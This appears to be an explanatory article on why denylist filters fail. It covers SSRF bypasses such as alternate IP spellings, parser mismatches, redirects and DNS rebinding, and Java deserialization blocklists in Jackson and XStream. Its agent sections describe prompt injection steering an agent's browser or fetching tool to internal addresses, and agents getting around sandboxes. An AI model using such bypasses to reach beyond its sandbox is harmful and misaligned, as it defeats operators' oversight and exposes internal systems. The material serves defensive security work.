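# Why denylist defenses fail and what that implies for sandboxing capable AI agents

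## Denylists, allowlists and server-side requests

A denylist permits everything except the items listed, while an allowlist forbids everything except the items listed. Both are old tools of computer security. Mail servers use them to filter attachments, firewalls to filter network connections, and web applications to filter the text that visitors type into forms. Many security products call a denylist a "blocklist". The older term "blacklist" is in decline, according to *CWE-184*, the entry on incomplete denylists in a public catalogue of software weaknesses that the non-profit MITRE maintains.

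A denylist stops a known harmful website by naming it, and an allowlist stops it by leaving it out. The two differ on items nobody thought of, such as a new file type or a second address for a familiar machine, which a denylist lets through and an allowlist stops. Whoever writes a denylist therefore has to know every harmful item in advance, whereas writing an allowlist requires knowing only what legitimate users need. Anything missing from the denylist allows a bypass, which is an input that the filter lets through even though it has the effect the filter exists to prevent.

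### Fail-safe defaults

The classic argument for allowlists appears in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of its eight design principles for shared computers is "fail-safe defaults": "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Saltzer and Schroeder credited this principle to a suggestion E. Glaser made in 1965.

Their main reason is that mistakes in an allowlist are easier to notice than mistakes in a denylist. Suppose an office keeps its payroll files in a shared folder. If the rule grants access to named staff and the administrator forgets a clerk, the clerk complains and is added the same day. If the rule instead excludes named contractors and the administrator forgets one, nobody complains, because most contractors will never try to open the folder and one who does so with bad intent has no reason to report it.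 Saltzer and Schroeder write that a mistake in a mechanism that gives permission tends to fail by refusing access, which is safe because people notice it quickly, while a mistake in a mechanism that excludes tends to fail by allowing access, which "may go unnoticed in normal use". Ordinary users do not test improper routes, so a hole in a denylist can go undetected for years.

A second reason is scale. They wrote that some objects in a large system will get too little thought, and that denying access to those by default is safer. Both reasons arise because security aims to prevent all unauthorised use, and proving that a system does so would require showing that somebody had anticipated every possible threat.

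Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. Their argument that allowlist mistakes fail safely holds when someone forgets to add an entry, but not when someone writes an entry too broadly. An overly broad entry lets through requests that should be blocked, as quietly as a gap in a denylist does.

### Server-side requests

When someone pastes a link into a chat, the chat service often shows a small preview with the page's title and a picture. To build the preview, the service's own server fetches the page, not the user's computer. *SSRF vs. Developers* (Wessels, Koch and colleagues, 2024) calls this a server-side request. Web applications make such requests for many other purposes, such as importing an external calendar or contacting a payment provider. In a link preview, the user picks the destination by design.

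Server-side request forgery (SSRF) means getting a server to send a request to a destination its operator did not intend. For example, an attacker can paste the address of a machine inside a company's network into a service that generates link previews. The company's server then fetches whatever is at that address and may display the result. *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)*, a page in MDN, Mozilla's reference for web developers, describes the same flaw in a service that fetches images. It adds that even an attacker who cannot see the response can sometimes tell whether a machine exists at an address from the time the request takes or the status code it returns.

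The attack is useful because the server can access services that the attacker cannot. *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* (2026), a university textbook chapter, gives two reasons. The first is that the server is usually behind the firewall that blocks outsiders, and the people who run internal services often don't check identity because outsiders cannot connect. OWASP's *Top Ten Proactive Controls 2024* (2024), from a non-profit that publishes guidance on web security, makes the same observation about services that accept connections only from their own machine. The chapter's second reason is that a server may automatically attach its own credentials to a request, so even an internal service that does check identity will accept it.

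The chapter's main example is the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One. The attacker made a service in the bank's cloud request security credentials from the cloud's metadata service, an internal source of configuration and keys for the cloud's machines. The attacker used those credentials to obtain personal and financial data on more than 100 million people. The chapter also attributes the breach to a misconfigured firewall and weak intrusion detection.

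The obvious defence is to check the destination before fetching. A shop whose server contacts only one payment provider can put that provider on an allowlist and refuse everything else. A link preview cannot use an allowlist, because it must fetch pages its operator has never heard of. It needs a denylist that blocks internal addresses and permits the rest of the internet.

Published guidance differs on whether that is acceptable. The page *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* reproduces OWASP's advice: "Do not mitigate SSRF via the use of a deny list". The October 2026 revision of MITRE's *CWE-918*, the catalogue's entry on SSRF, recommends an allowlist wherever the operator knows the destinations. Where a product has to connect to arbitrary ones, it suggests a denylist, rates the effectiveness "Moderate", and comments that this "might be the strongest option available". MITRE's advice is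 better for link previews, because OWASP's rule would in practice abolish the feature. But as Wessels and colleagues point out, the quality of such a denylist depends on how much its author knows about where the software will run. A list of the usual local addresses may be adequate in an office and still leave the metadata service exposed once somebody moves the application to a cloud. An operator can rely less on the list by sending all previews through a separate machine that has no route to the internal network.

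Many developers use neither a denylist nor an allowlist. Wessels and colleagues analysed 27,078 open-source applications written in the web language PHP and found 141 that passed user-supplied addresses to a fetching function in a potentially insecure way. More than half of those had no defence at all.

### Four ways a filter fails

A filter can fail because its list is incomplete, because one target has several names, because the program that checks an input interprets it differently from the program that acts on it, or because a permitted item leads to a forbidden one. A single system can have more than one of these faults.

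Denylists fail most plainly when they are incomplete. MITRE observes that developers often write them as a quick fix and that they tend to cover only the best-known bad inputs. One product in its catalogue stopped users from automatically running .EXE files but accepted .LNK files, which are Windows shortcuts. Another, a programming interface for generating text with language models, had a denylist of characters that could lead out of a permitted folder. The list omitted the backslash, which Windows uses to separate folder names, so an attacker could delete arbitrary files on Windows machines. Testing on another operating system would not have revealed the problem. Some denylists, such as those of hostile websites, can never be complete because anyone can register a new domain.

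A denylist can fail when one destination has several names. In IPv4, the older and still very common version of the internet's addressing system, a computer can send messages to itself through a loopback address, which lets programs on the same machine talk to each other. An IPv4 address has 32 binary digits, and the loopback range fixes only the first eight, so it contains 2^24, or 16,777,216, addresses. A message to any of them "loops back inside the host" (Cotton and Vegoda, 2010, *Special Use IPv4 Addresses*), although ordinarily only 127.0.0.1 is used. A denylist that names only that address therefore misses the other 16,777,215, and testing it with 127.0.0.1 won't reveal the gap.

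The range's size is a historical accident. According to *Unicast Use of the Formerly Reserved 127/8* (Schoen, Gilmore and Täht, 2022), Jon Postel, who administered internet numbers in the early years, reserved it in 1981, apparently with no particular plan for it. Addresses were not yet scarce. The paper proposes keeping 65,536 loopback addresses and releasing the rest for general use, but the official registry, IANA's *IPv4 Special-Purpose Address Space* (2009), still assigned the whole range to loopback as of its October 2025 update. IPv6, the newer system, has a single loopback address.

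Some of the missed addresses lead to nothing worth attacking, because a program that listens only on 127.0.0.1 will not answer on them. A program that listens on all of its machine's addresses will, and Schoen and colleagues also mention a common Linux service for looking up domain names that listens on a different loopback address. Listing the whole range in the denylist, instead of the single address, closes this gap. However, a domain's owner can point its name at any address, so a filter also has to look up the name and check the resulting address. Multiple names for one target do much less harm with an allowlist, because it refuses an unlisted name for a permitted machine until someone reports the problem and the operator adds the name.

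The third fault, a parser mismatch, arises because one program usually checks an input and another acts on it. MITRE's *Interpretation Conflict* defines the general weakness as one product handling inputs or steps differently from another and acting wrongly as a result. Web addresses can often be read in more than one way. For example, the same digits represent different numbers in decimal and octal, and MITRE lists a case in which this kind of confusion defeated a protection against SSRF because the checker approved one destination and the fetcher went to another. Wessels and colleagues recommend using well-established parsers instead of home-made ones.

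The checker and the fetcher can also end up with different IP addresses if each looks up the domain name separately, because the domain's owner can change the answer between the two lookups. The remedy is to look the name up once and connect to the IP address that passed the check. Allowlists are also vulnerable to parser mismatches, since the checker can read a URL as pointing to a permitted site when the fetcher will read it differently.

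The last fault can occur even when the filter reads the address correctly. A web server can respond to a request with a redirect, which tells the fetcher to request a different address. If the filter checks only the first address, a harmless-looking page can redirect the fetcher to a forbidden one. An April 2026 advisory in GCVE's *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF)*, a database listing of known vulnerabilities, describes this fault in LangChain, a toolkit for building software on language models. One of LangChain's functions validated the initial address and then fetched the page with redirects enabled. The programmer can either refuse redirects or repeat the check after each one.

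Redirects are one instance of a broader pattern that security engineers call the "confused deputy", in which a component with more access carries out a request for a party with less. MITRE's *CWE-441* illustrates it with a computer chip. The chip's access rules block untrusted code from reading certain secrets but allow access by the component that copies data around the chip, which needs it for its ordinary work. The untrusted code can use the copier to fetch the secrets because the copier makes the request under its own identity. MITRE's remedy is for the intermediary to pass on the original requester's identity, so that the final check applies to that requester. An allowlist alone gives no protection here, because permitting a service also permits whatever that service can be made to do, unless something else prevents it.

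### Agents and sandboxes

An agent is an AI model that works toward a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a shell, which is a program that accepts typed commands. To fix a bug, for example, an agent may read the files, run the tests, look up the documentation, change the code and run the tests again. Developers commonly run agents inside a sandbox, an environment meant to limit which files, programs and network destinations the code inside it can reach. Saltzer and Schroeder defined a forerunner of this idea in their glossary. They used "confinement" to mean letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release them.

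A sandbox restricts files, commands and destinations, and for each the developer has to choose whether to allow or block anything not listed. Some developers rely almost entirely on a denylist, which allows anything it doesn't list. An August 2026 advisory in CIRCL's *Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs* reports that when the coding tool Continue ran unattended, its only barrier to destructive commands was an incomplete denylist.

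A tool that fetches web pages for an agent works much like a link preview. The model writes an address, a separate program fetches the page, and the text comes back to the model. That program may run on a machine with access to an inner network or a cloud's metadata service. An agent doing research needs pages that its operator cannot name beforehand, so the operator, like that of a chat service, ends up permitting the internet and trying to list the exceptions. All four faults then apply. MITRE marks SSRF as "Often Prevalent" in AI and machine-learning products, and its examples include a toolkit for language models that would fetch images from any address. Attackers exploited this flaw in April 2026 to scan for open network services.

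In a chat, a person picks the address. An agent may take one from its user or from a web page whose author planted instructions for the agent (a prompt injection), or it may compose one itself during its task. The filter may also have to work in the other direction. A link-preview filter keeps outsiders away from the internal network, whereas a sandbox often has to keep the code inside it from reaching the outside. The sandboxes that agents got around in 2026 failed to do this.

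## URL filters against server-side request forgery

Years before anyone built a web-fetching tool for an AI agent, web developers ran servers that fetched whatever page a user asked for, and they had to keep those servers from reaching internal machines. Much of the public knowledge about how the URL filters they used fail goes back to a talk that Cheng-Da Tsai, who works under the name Orange Tsai, gave at the Black Hat USA security conference on July 27, 2017. Tsai was a consultant at the Taiwanese security firm DEVCORE.

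### Two readings of one address

In *A New Era of SSRF*, Tsai (2017) reported more than 20 vulnerabilities in well-known programming languages and web applications and traced them to a single cause. He searched for them using a fuzzer, a program that feeds other software many odd inputs and records what goes wrong. His targets included the built-in libraries that Python, PHP, Perl, Ruby, Java and JavaScript use to handle web addresses, and the download programs Wget and cURL.

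A URL filter can fail when it and the requester, the code that opens the connection, parse the same address differently. The filter's parser extracts the host, which is the machine the request will go to, and the filter checks it. If the host passes, the application gives the requester the original address. The requester parses it again with its own code and, for some malformed addresses, gets a different host.

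Such disagreements arise easily because the URL format is complicated. Under RFC 3986, the standard Tsai cites, the part of a URL that names the host can also include a user name before the host and a port number after it, and it ends at the next slash, question mark or number sign. cURL, PHP and Python all sometimes got the end of this part wrong. In his slides for *A New Era of SSRF*, Tsai also points out that there is more than one standard, and that each language has its own implementation regardless. In one comparison of cURL with eight parsers from other languages, he found that five, including the usual ones in PHP, Go and Node.js, could be made to pick a different host from cURL. A programmer who checked addresses with one of those five and fetched pages with cURL had an unsafe filter, even if the denylist was complete.

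Some other flaws let an attacker insert line breaks into a request, so that a different kind of service, such as a mail server or a database, could interpret part of it as commands. This made SSRF more dangerous because an attacker who got past the filter could do more than fetch pages. All ten libraries in Tsai's summary had at least two of the weaknesses he tested for.

The maintainers repaired libraries one by one. PHP fixed one mismatch in version 7.0.13, and the cURL team quickly patched another in version 7.54. Tsai got past the cURL patch with a small change to the input and reported it again. The team declined to change anything, replying that cURL "sort of assumes that you pass it correct input". That assumption is defensible for a download program, since most of its users type in addresses they want to visit, but it suits a filter badly because the input may come from an attacker.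 Repairing single libraries also cannot fully solve the problem, because two libraries can each handle a malformed address reasonably and still be unsafe together.

Even the maintainers could lose track of which flaws they had fixed. In November 2017, four months after the talk, the Python developer Victor Stinner opened a ticket about it in Python's bug tracker, titled *[Security] A New Era of SSRF* (Stinner, 2017). He wrote that an earlier report probably covered the same flaws, but that "it would be nice to double check".

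Tsai advises application developers to build the request from the host name and IP address that passed the check and discard the text the user supplied. This leaves nothing ambiguous for the requester to parse, so the advice doesn't depend on any library being correct.

Allowlists need the same care. A February 2026 advisory in GCVE's listing *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)*, published more than eight years after Tsai's talk, concerns webpack, a tool that bundles web application code. An experimental webpack feature downloads resources from the web during the build and uses an allowlist to restrict where they come from. An attacker could craft a URL whose user-name part misled the check, and webpack would then fetch from a host outside the list.

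### One machine, many spellings

The finding in Tsai's talk that earned the largest reward began with a much simpler bypass. GitHub Enterprise is a version of the code-hosting service GitHub that companies run on their own servers. It offers webhooks, which send a message to an address the user chooses when something happens in a project. To stop webhooks from reaching the server itself, GitHub used an existing denylist library that blocked "localhost", 127.0.0.1 and similar entries. Tsai got past it by writing the local machine's address in a short numeric form missing from the list.

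The bypass alone gave Tsai little, because GitHub's webhooks refused redirects, allowed only HTTP and HTTPS, and could send only POST requests. But it was the first of four flaws that he combined to run his own code on the server. His demonstration worked on GitHub Enterprise versions before 2.8.7. GitHub named his report the best in a promotion for the third anniversary of its bug bounty programme, and the reward was $12,500, according to his slides.

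The library failed because it compared text, while an IPv4 address is a 32-digit binary number that people can write in many ways. *Mitigating SSRF in 2023* (2023), by the security-testing firm Include Security, lists decimal, octal and hexadecimal forms, shortened forms and IPv6 equivalents, and concludes that "hand-rolling a blocklist is a cursed idea". Adding each newly discovered spelling to the list would be endless. It is better to convert the address to its number first and compare that number with forbidden ranges, so that a single entry covers every spelling of an address.

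### A range missing from the list

A filter that compares addresses as numbers can still fail if its list of ranges is incomplete. The JavaScript package ssrfcheck comes with a list of unsafe addresses. According to *CVE-2025-8267* (2025), an advisory from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, that list omitted the multicast range, 224.0.0.0/4. Multicast addresses deliver one message to many machines at once. The "/4" means that only the first four of an address's 32 bits are fixed, so the range holds about 268 million addresses, a sixteenth of all IPv4 addresses. Every version up to 1.1.1 had the gap, and version 1.2.0 closed it.

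The flaw probably posed only a modest danger in practice. Liran Tal, who found it, writes in the advisory (Tal, 2026, in *CVE-2025-8267*) that multicast mostly runs over protocols that a typical SSRF attack would not use. INCIBE nevertheless rates the flaw's severity as high, at 8.2 out of 10.

The case is instructive because little stood in the way of a complete list. Tal points out in *Bypassing SSRF Safeguards in ssrfcheck* that two other popular packages, private-ip and ipaddr.js, already classed multicast as reserved. In Tal's test, ssrfcheck correctly refused both the local machine's name and a private address in an unusual numeric format. Its author had considered the subtler problem of alternative spellings but left out multicast, which makes up a sixteenth of the address space.

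A programmer can lower the risk of such omissions by defining what a public address is and refusing all others. *SSRF Protection*, from the documentation of the PHP web framework Nette, describes a default policy that accepts only encrypted requests on the standard port to public IP addresses. It rejects multicast addresses whatever the settings. The programmer still has to define "public" correctly, but needs to do so only once, in a library that many applications share.

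### Destinations that change after the check

A redirect can send the fetcher to a different address after a filter has correctly approved the first one. WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites, has a family of functions for fetching untrusted addresses that are documented as guarding against both redirection and request forgery. Wessels and colleagues tested these functions with a page that returned a redirect. All of them followed it except the one that requests only a page's headers. The researchers reported the behaviour to WordPress. LangChain's advisory of April 2026 described much the same fault.

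The usual fixes are to refuse redirects or to check again after each one, but both depend on the programmer knowing that redirects happen. PHP's most common function for reading a file or a web page follows redirects by default, while its cURL extension does not. Wessels and colleagues examined 237 places in PHP code and found that only four changed the default, all by switching redirects off.

DNS rebinding can bypass a URL filter without a redirect, by changing a domain's IP address between the check and the request. Tsai explained it in 2017 using MyBB, a program for running discussion forums. MyBB looked up the host's IP address, checked it against a denylist and then passed the original URL to cURL, which looked up the address again. An attacker who controlled the domain's DNS could return a harmless public address for the first lookup and the address of the forum's own machine for the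 second.

Tsai chose MyBB as his example because WordPress had still not fixed the three bypasses he had found in it, which had been on file since February 25, 2017. Wessels and colleagues later reported that WordPress was still open to DNS rebinding, and WordPress closed their report as a duplicate of one from 2017, which may well have been Tsai's.

Rebinding depends on timing, so it often fails. Include Security tried it on a small sample program by repeatedly requesting a domain name that alternated between two addresses. Some attempts were refused and others reached the wrong page, but eventually one returned the internal page. A filter that usually works is therefore weak protection against a program that can keep repeating the same request.

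MyBB had a second fault in the same few lines. Domain names may contain letters outside the English alphabet, which software has to convert before it can look up the name. cURL did the conversion, but the function MyBB used for its check did not, so the lookup returned no addresses. MyBB consulted its denylist only when the lookup had returned an address, so it skipped the check and fetched the page. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, a failed lookup would have ended the request.

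### Why the filter should connect to the address it checked

Checking a domain name more carefully cannot stop rebinding, because the name's owner can change which IP address it resolves to at any time. The owner cannot change an address the program already has, so the remedy is to look up the name once, check the address, and connect to that same address. Security engineers call this IP pinning. The request still carries the host name, because one machine often serves many websites and uses the name to select the right one.

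Wessels and colleagues call pinning the only reliable defence against attacks on local machines that does not unduly restrict the feature. An equivalent method is to check the address in the networking code just before the connection opens. *Preventing Server Side Request Forgery in Golang*, a 2019 programmer's article, recommends this for Go because of rebinding, in which a special DNS server returns a safe address for the program's own lookup and the target's address when the program connects. Include Security's SafeURL libraries, released in 2016, do the same for other languages.

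Checking the IP address at the moment of connection prevents more than DNS rebinding. Even if the requester misreads the URL, the check applies to the machine it is about to contact. Any unusual spelling of the address has already been converted to a number by then. The check also covers redirects, as long as the same library makes every request, because each redirect either opens a new connection or reuses one that has passed. Of the faults described so far, only an incomplete list of ranges remains, as in ssrfcheck.

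Include Security acknowledges several limits. Some organisations give internal machines public addresses and rely on a firewall to block outsiders, so a list of private ranges does not cover those machines. IPv6 has several ways to embed IPv4 addresses, which makes complete coverage hard. Developers also have to remember to use the safe library every time, although most languages offer many others. Some applications fetch pages through a separate program, such as a browser that converts web pages to PDFs, and that program's connections bypass the library.

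Include Security also tried a broader version that intercepted every connection a program made. It abandoned the idea because an application may legitimately need to contact internal machines for some requests but not others, and the two kinds are hard to distinguish from that far below the application.

### Fetching tools for AI agents

Agent developers have already run into the last of these limits. CrewAI is a framework for building groups of agents, and its package crewai-tools supplies them with ready-made tools. An advisory of October 19, 2026 in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* reports that the package had a function to refuse private addresses, but that its tool for controlling a Chrome browser never called it. An attacker could use prompt injection to direct the browser to the machine it ran on or to other internal addresses. The flaw affected versions up to 1.15.28. Calling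 the existing function would be the first step of a repair, but a browser also follows redirects and loads further addresses automatically, so checking only the starting address would miss these later requests.

Similar flaws have appeared in software for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting language models to outside tools. MCP Security Standard's *MCP-NET-01 — URL Validation and SSRF Mitigation* cites a 2025 SSRF vulnerability in markdownify-mcp, an MCP server, meaning a program that offers tools under the standard. Vulners' *Spring AI MCP Security* describes another in a security component. When setting up logins, this component fetched addresses from untrusted sources without checking whether they led to internal machines, even though the MCP specification requires protection against SSRF.

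In a June 2026 draft of security advice for MCP servers, a personal proposal and not a standard, Mohiuddin says a tool server should treat every address it receives from a model as untrusted, because anyone who can influence the text the model reads can influence the addresses it passes to its tools. Mohiuddin adds that blocking the literal address of a cloud's metadata service is a naive defence, since redirects and DNS rebinding both get past it. Web filters have long had the same problems, and the same technical fixes apply here.

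Engineers disagree more about where to put the check. *MCP-NET-01* calls for every tool server to check addresses in its own code, with firewall rules as an addition but not a replacement. Include Security prefers a proxy, a separate machine through which all outgoing web traffic must pass. Its example is Smokescreen, a free program from the payment company Stripe, which refuses requests to internal addresses by default and lets an operator permit or block domains for each application. Once the proxy works, the operator can have the firewall block all direct requests so that no application can bypass the proxy. This is an outbound network control, a rule about destinations that is enforced from outside the restricted program.

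For agents, the proxy seems the better main defence. An agent may have dozens of tools from different authors, and in the CrewAI case the author of one tool left out a check that the package already contained. A proxy doesn't depend on each author remembering to add the check. However, it takes more work to maintain, and network controls are poor at protecting services on the same machine as the application, because that traffic may never leave the machine. An operator who cannot move the fetching tool to its own machine still needs the check in the code, and should also require a login on internal services, as Include Security advises.

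### How often PHP developers had any defence

The relevant code in the CrewAI and Spring AI cases had no filter. Wessels and colleagues measured how common this is among PHP web applications. They downloaded every PHP project on GitHub with at least 26 stars, which users give to projects they like. Their tool then traced each program backwards from 15 functions that can make network requests to check whether the address could come from a user. They call a path from user input to a request a data flow.

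| Stage of the study by Wessels and colleagues | Number |
|---|---|
| Projects downloaded | 30,870 |
| Projects the tool analysed successfully | 27,078 |
| Projects with at least one suspicious data flow | 1,040 |
| Projects in which a user controls the significant part of the address | 141 |
| Data flows left for inspection by hand | 237 |
| Of these, data flows in real applications | 158 |

The researchers then read the code behind all 237 flows. Seventy-one belonged to hacking tools, including programs made deliberately vulnerable for practice, and eight to tests or examples. Of the 158 in real applications, 39 were trivial to exploit, 18 were false alarms, and 101 needed closer study. In 65 of those 101, an attacker could control the host.

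In their abstract, Wessels and colleagues describe the great majority of the 237 flows as vulnerable, but their detailed counts support a somewhat narrower claim. In real applications, 104 of 158 flows were either trivial to exploit or let an attacker choose the host. The study has stronger evidence about defences. It found only two applications, with three flows between them, with a proper custom defence, and both used an allowlist.

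Missing defences were more common than defeated ones, so attackers of these applications would seldom have needed Tsai's techniques. More than half of the 141 projects had no defence. Of the flows that Wessels and colleagues sorted by type of validation, 38 had none, 26 had something like an allowlist and 10 had something like a denylist. They counted 14 validations as broken. Only six of the 237 flows checked the host, the part of a URL that determines where the request goes. None looked up the host's IP address, so no denylist in the sample could have withstood DNS rebinding.

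PHP itself is part of the explanation. Of the 158 flows in real applications, 85 ended in `file_get_contents`, which many programmers know as a way to read a file from disk but which also accepts web addresses. Programmers who don't know this can write a server-side request without intending to, and they have no reason to defend against its misuse. Some developers had evidently tried to restrict such functions to local files, but their checks also accepted addresses for FTP, an older file-transfer protocol. Wessels and colleagues propose that languages should require programmers to request network access explicitly.

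Ready-made defences existed, but few projects used them. Symfony was the only one of the 11 PHP frameworks surveyed that offered working protection, though three of the standalone libraries for making requests also did. Only four of the 30,870 projects searched used any of these, and one of the four was by a maintainer of such a library. Documentation was sometimes misleading. WordPress's documentation described the output of one of its cleaning functions as safe to use in web requests, although the function does nothing against SSRF, and the study found a plugin that relied on it alone.

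The study covers only open-source code in one language, and its tool failed on very complex applications, which may have had more experienced developers. It also assumed that an attacker could reach every piece of code, including pages behind a login. Nineteen of the findings were in archived or abandoned projects. None of these limits is likely to reverse the main result, but a survey of large commercial services might find fewer unprotected requests and more filters with subtle faults.

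### When an allowlist is enough

Wessels and colleagues consider a denylist of domain names insufficient in principle, because an attacker can always register a new domain or take over an existing one. A denylist of IP addresses can work if the program resolves the name once and pins the result, and if the developer knows every internal address in the environment where the application will run. No application in the study met these conditions.

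If an allowlist names only hosts that the developer trusts, checking the URL is enough without any protection against rebinding, because no attacker controls the hosts' domain names. According to the study, this also requires a complete and up-to-date list, a well-tested parser, and a check that covers the whole URL.

In one of the study's cases, LibreX, a program that gathers results from several search engines, was meant to fetch images only from a short allowlist of harmless domains. Its developers had written their own function to extract the domain from a URL, and an attacker could craft an address for which the function returned a permitted domain while the request went to another machine. One of the two sound applications also compared the host with an allowlist, but it extracted the host with PHP's standard parser.

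Some developers use no list and instead put a fixed prefix before the user's text, so that every address seems to start with their own site. Include Security shows that this can also fail, because crafted text can change the prefix's role in the URL. The other sound application in the study avoided the problem by hard-coding the site in full and letting users fill in only a small part near the end of the address.

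### OWASP's advice and its exception

The best-known guidance on SSRF is an entry in OWASP's 2021 list of the ten most serious risks to web applications. *A10:2021* (2021) tells developers to enforce the protocol, port and destination with an allowlist, disable redirects and watch for DNS rebinding. Its rule against denylists, quoted earlier, also covers regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. OWASP rejects denylists because attackers have the lists, tools and skills to get past them. It also recommends that firewalls block all but essential internal traffic and that operators put the fetching function on a separate network.

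SecurityWeek's *Two New Web Application Risk Categories Added to OWASP Top 10* (2025) reports that the near-final draft of the 2025 list moved SSRF into broken access control, a broader category that ranks first. OWASP's preference for allowlists has not changed. In its 2024 proactive controls, OWASP again tells developers to check the targets of outgoing requests against an allowlist.

OWASP's more detailed guidance, the *Server-Side Request Forgery Prevention Cheat Sheet*, is less absolute than the 2021 rule. It gives separate defences for two basic cases. In the first, an application contacts only identified and trusted applications, as when a registration form passes new employees' details to a personnel system. The cheat sheet describes an allowlist as viable in this case.

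The exception is for features that have to accept any address. *SSRF*, a set of course notes based partly on the cheat sheet, advises using a denylist when an allowlist is not feasible, and says it must cover at least the local machine and all private address ranges. If the application checks names before looking them up, the list must also include every domain name in internal use. Those names can be left out if the application looks up each name first, checks the resulting address, and then connects to that same address.

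## Blocklists of Java classes in Jackson and XStream

A developer writing a URL filter can at least look up which address ranges are internal, because the address space is finite and IANA publishes a register of the special ranges. No such register exists for Java classes that an attacker can misuse. The maintainers of Jackson and XStream, two widely used Java libraries, tried for years to list these classes, and both projects eventually moved to allowlists.

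### How data can choose which code runs

A Java program keeps its information in objects. Each object belongs to a class, which defines the data the object holds and the code, called methods, that acts on it. To save an object or send it over a network, a program turns it into text or bytes, a step called serialization. Deserialization rebuilds the object from that text or those bytes. Jackson does both mainly with JSON, the usual text format of web services, and XStream does both with XML.

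To rebuild an object, the library has to know its class. Often the program's own code specifies the class, as when a checkout page accepts only orders. But some fields can hold several kinds of object, and then the incoming data may name the class to build. XStream works this way, according to its advisory *CVE-2021-21348*, so an attacker who can alter the data can substitute objects of another class.

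This is dangerous because building an object can run some of its class's own code, with values taken from the data. *An In-depth Study of Java Deserialization Remote-Code Execution Exploits and Vulnerabilities* (Sayar, Bartel and colleagues, 2022) defines a "gadget" as a method that works on objects or fields an attacker can control. Attackers link gadgets into a chain that ends in something useful to them, such as running a command on the server. The program doesn't have to use the classes involved, as long as they are in a library it can load. Checking the result's type afterwards is too late, because the chain has already run. In 2016, according to Sayar and colleagues, an attacker used a Java deserialization flaw to take control of 2,000 computers at San Francisco's transport agency.

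### Jackson's list, 2017 to 2021

Jackson lets the data name arbitrary classes only if a developer turns on default typing or sets up something equivalent for a particular field. An attack also requires the application to accept JSON from untrusted senders and have a library with a suitable gadget. The applications were therefore partly at fault. Jackson's maintainers explain on their criteria page that they accepted the reports anyway because their documentation had not warned developers about the feature.

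The first advisory, CVE-2017-7525, appeared in 2017. (CVE numbers identify entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.) The maintainers responded with a denylist of classes that Jackson would refuse to build. Red Hat's *CVE-2017-17485* describes the third advisory of that year as extending the first two by blocking more classes. After that, Jackson's release notes list new blocks in seven consecutive releases, under titles such as "Block one more gadget type" and "Block yet another deserialization gadget".

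| Jackson release | Date | Entries blocking classes | CVE numbers given in those entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9.4 | January 24, 2018 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.9.5 | March 26, 2018 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.9.6 | June 12, 2018 | 3 | 3 |
| 2.9.7 | September 19, 2018 | 1 | 4 |
| 2.9.8 | December 15, 2018 | 1 | 3 |
| 2.9.9 | May 16, 2019 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.9.10 | September 21, 2019 | 10 | 6 |

These entries give 18 CVE numbers. An October 2019 article by the security company Sonatype names five more, bringing the total to 23: three numbered in 2017, twelve in 2018 and eight in 2019. Sonatype classed all of these fixes as partial or incomplete. The final total is higher because the maintainers kept patching the 2.9 line until January 6, 2021. IBM's *Polymorphic deserialization with jackson-databind in the XOM* put the number at nearly 30 when it was written, and explains that each new gadget class received its own CVE.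 By version 2.9.10.6, the blocklist held about 90 classes from 30 to 40 libraries.

Jackson's maintainers had to block one class at least three times. The class belongs to Xalan, a library for transforming XML, and Jackson blocked it in version 2.9.10, according to OSV's *GHSA-qmqc-x3r4-6v39* (2020). But developers sometimes copy a library into their own product and rename it to avoid version conflicts. In June 2020, an advisory in GCVE's database reported a copy of the class in the data tool Apache Drill under a longer name, and GCVE's *CVE-2020-35728* (2020) reported another that December under a name beginning with Oracle's. The denylist compared names, so each renamed copy got past it, much as an unusual spelling of 127.0.0.1 got past GitHub's webhook filter.

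### The allowlist in version 2.10

Jackson's lead developer, Tatu Saloranta (screen name cowtowncoder), explained in the project's issue *Add abstraction PolymorphicTypeValidator* that the approach was changing because the set of dangerous classes "is unbounded" and blocking them one by one could not work in the long term. Version 2.10.0 came out on September 26, 2019, five days after the release that added ten entries to the old list.

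Jackson 2.10 introduced a validator, which decides whether Jackson may build a class that the data names. The validator first checks the declared type of the field. For example, if a drawing program declares that a field holds a Shape, a class its own developers wrote, they can permit every kind of Shape at once, because those classes are unlikely to include anyone else's gadgets. If the declared type is not enough to decide, the validator checks each class name when it first appears in the data. A new method for turning on default typing requires the developer to supply a validator. The old methods still worked in 2.10, but the maintainers marked them as unsafe and scheduled them for removal in version 3.0.

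The maintainers then stopped adding to the denylist in stages. From September 15, 2020, they added a class only if it came with Java itself or with a public library that at least 20 others depended on. During 2021 they raised that threshold to 200, then 500, 1,000 and 2,000, and after December 31 they accepted no more reports of classes to block. An application on the old version that used an obscure library with a gadget was no safer than before. The maintainers had decided that blocking such classes was no longer worth the work.

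### XStream's 29 advisories in nine months

XStream's developers had offered an allowlist much earlier. In February 2014, after a flaw that let attackers run commands, they released version 1.4.7 with a "security framework" in which a developer could specify the permitted classes. If the developer did not, XStream used a denylist so that existing programs would keep working. From 2017, it printed a warning when a program relied on the denylist. *CAMEL-15877*, a ticket from Apache Camel, which used XStream, quotes the warning about using a "predefined black list on your own risk".

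XStream's news page lists the fixes that followed. Version 1.4.14, in November 2020, fixed one vulnerability in the fallback configuration. Version 1.4.15 fixed two in December, 1.4.16 fixed eleven in March 2021, 1.4.17 fixed one in May and 1.4.18 fixed fourteen on August 22. The flaw fixed in November had been public since 2017 as a fault in a plugin for the web framework Struts. Several of the eleven flaws fixed in March let an attacker run code. Two others allowed server-side request forgery, so an attacker blocked by a URL filter might have reached the internal network through an XML parser.

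For the March fixes, the maintainers tried broader entries that blocked whole families of related classes, including every subclass of Java's basic class for reading a byte stream, according to an Ubuntu changelog. Fifteen more vulnerabilities followed within six months.

XStream's maintainers made an allowlist the default in version 1.4.18. In the release note, which openSUSE (2021) reproduces, they wrote of the denylist that "this approach has failed", because Java's standard classes alone include dozens that can be used in an attack. An XStream advisory, OSV's *GHSA-64xx-cq4q-mf44*, states more generally that the denylist "cannot be secured for general purpose".

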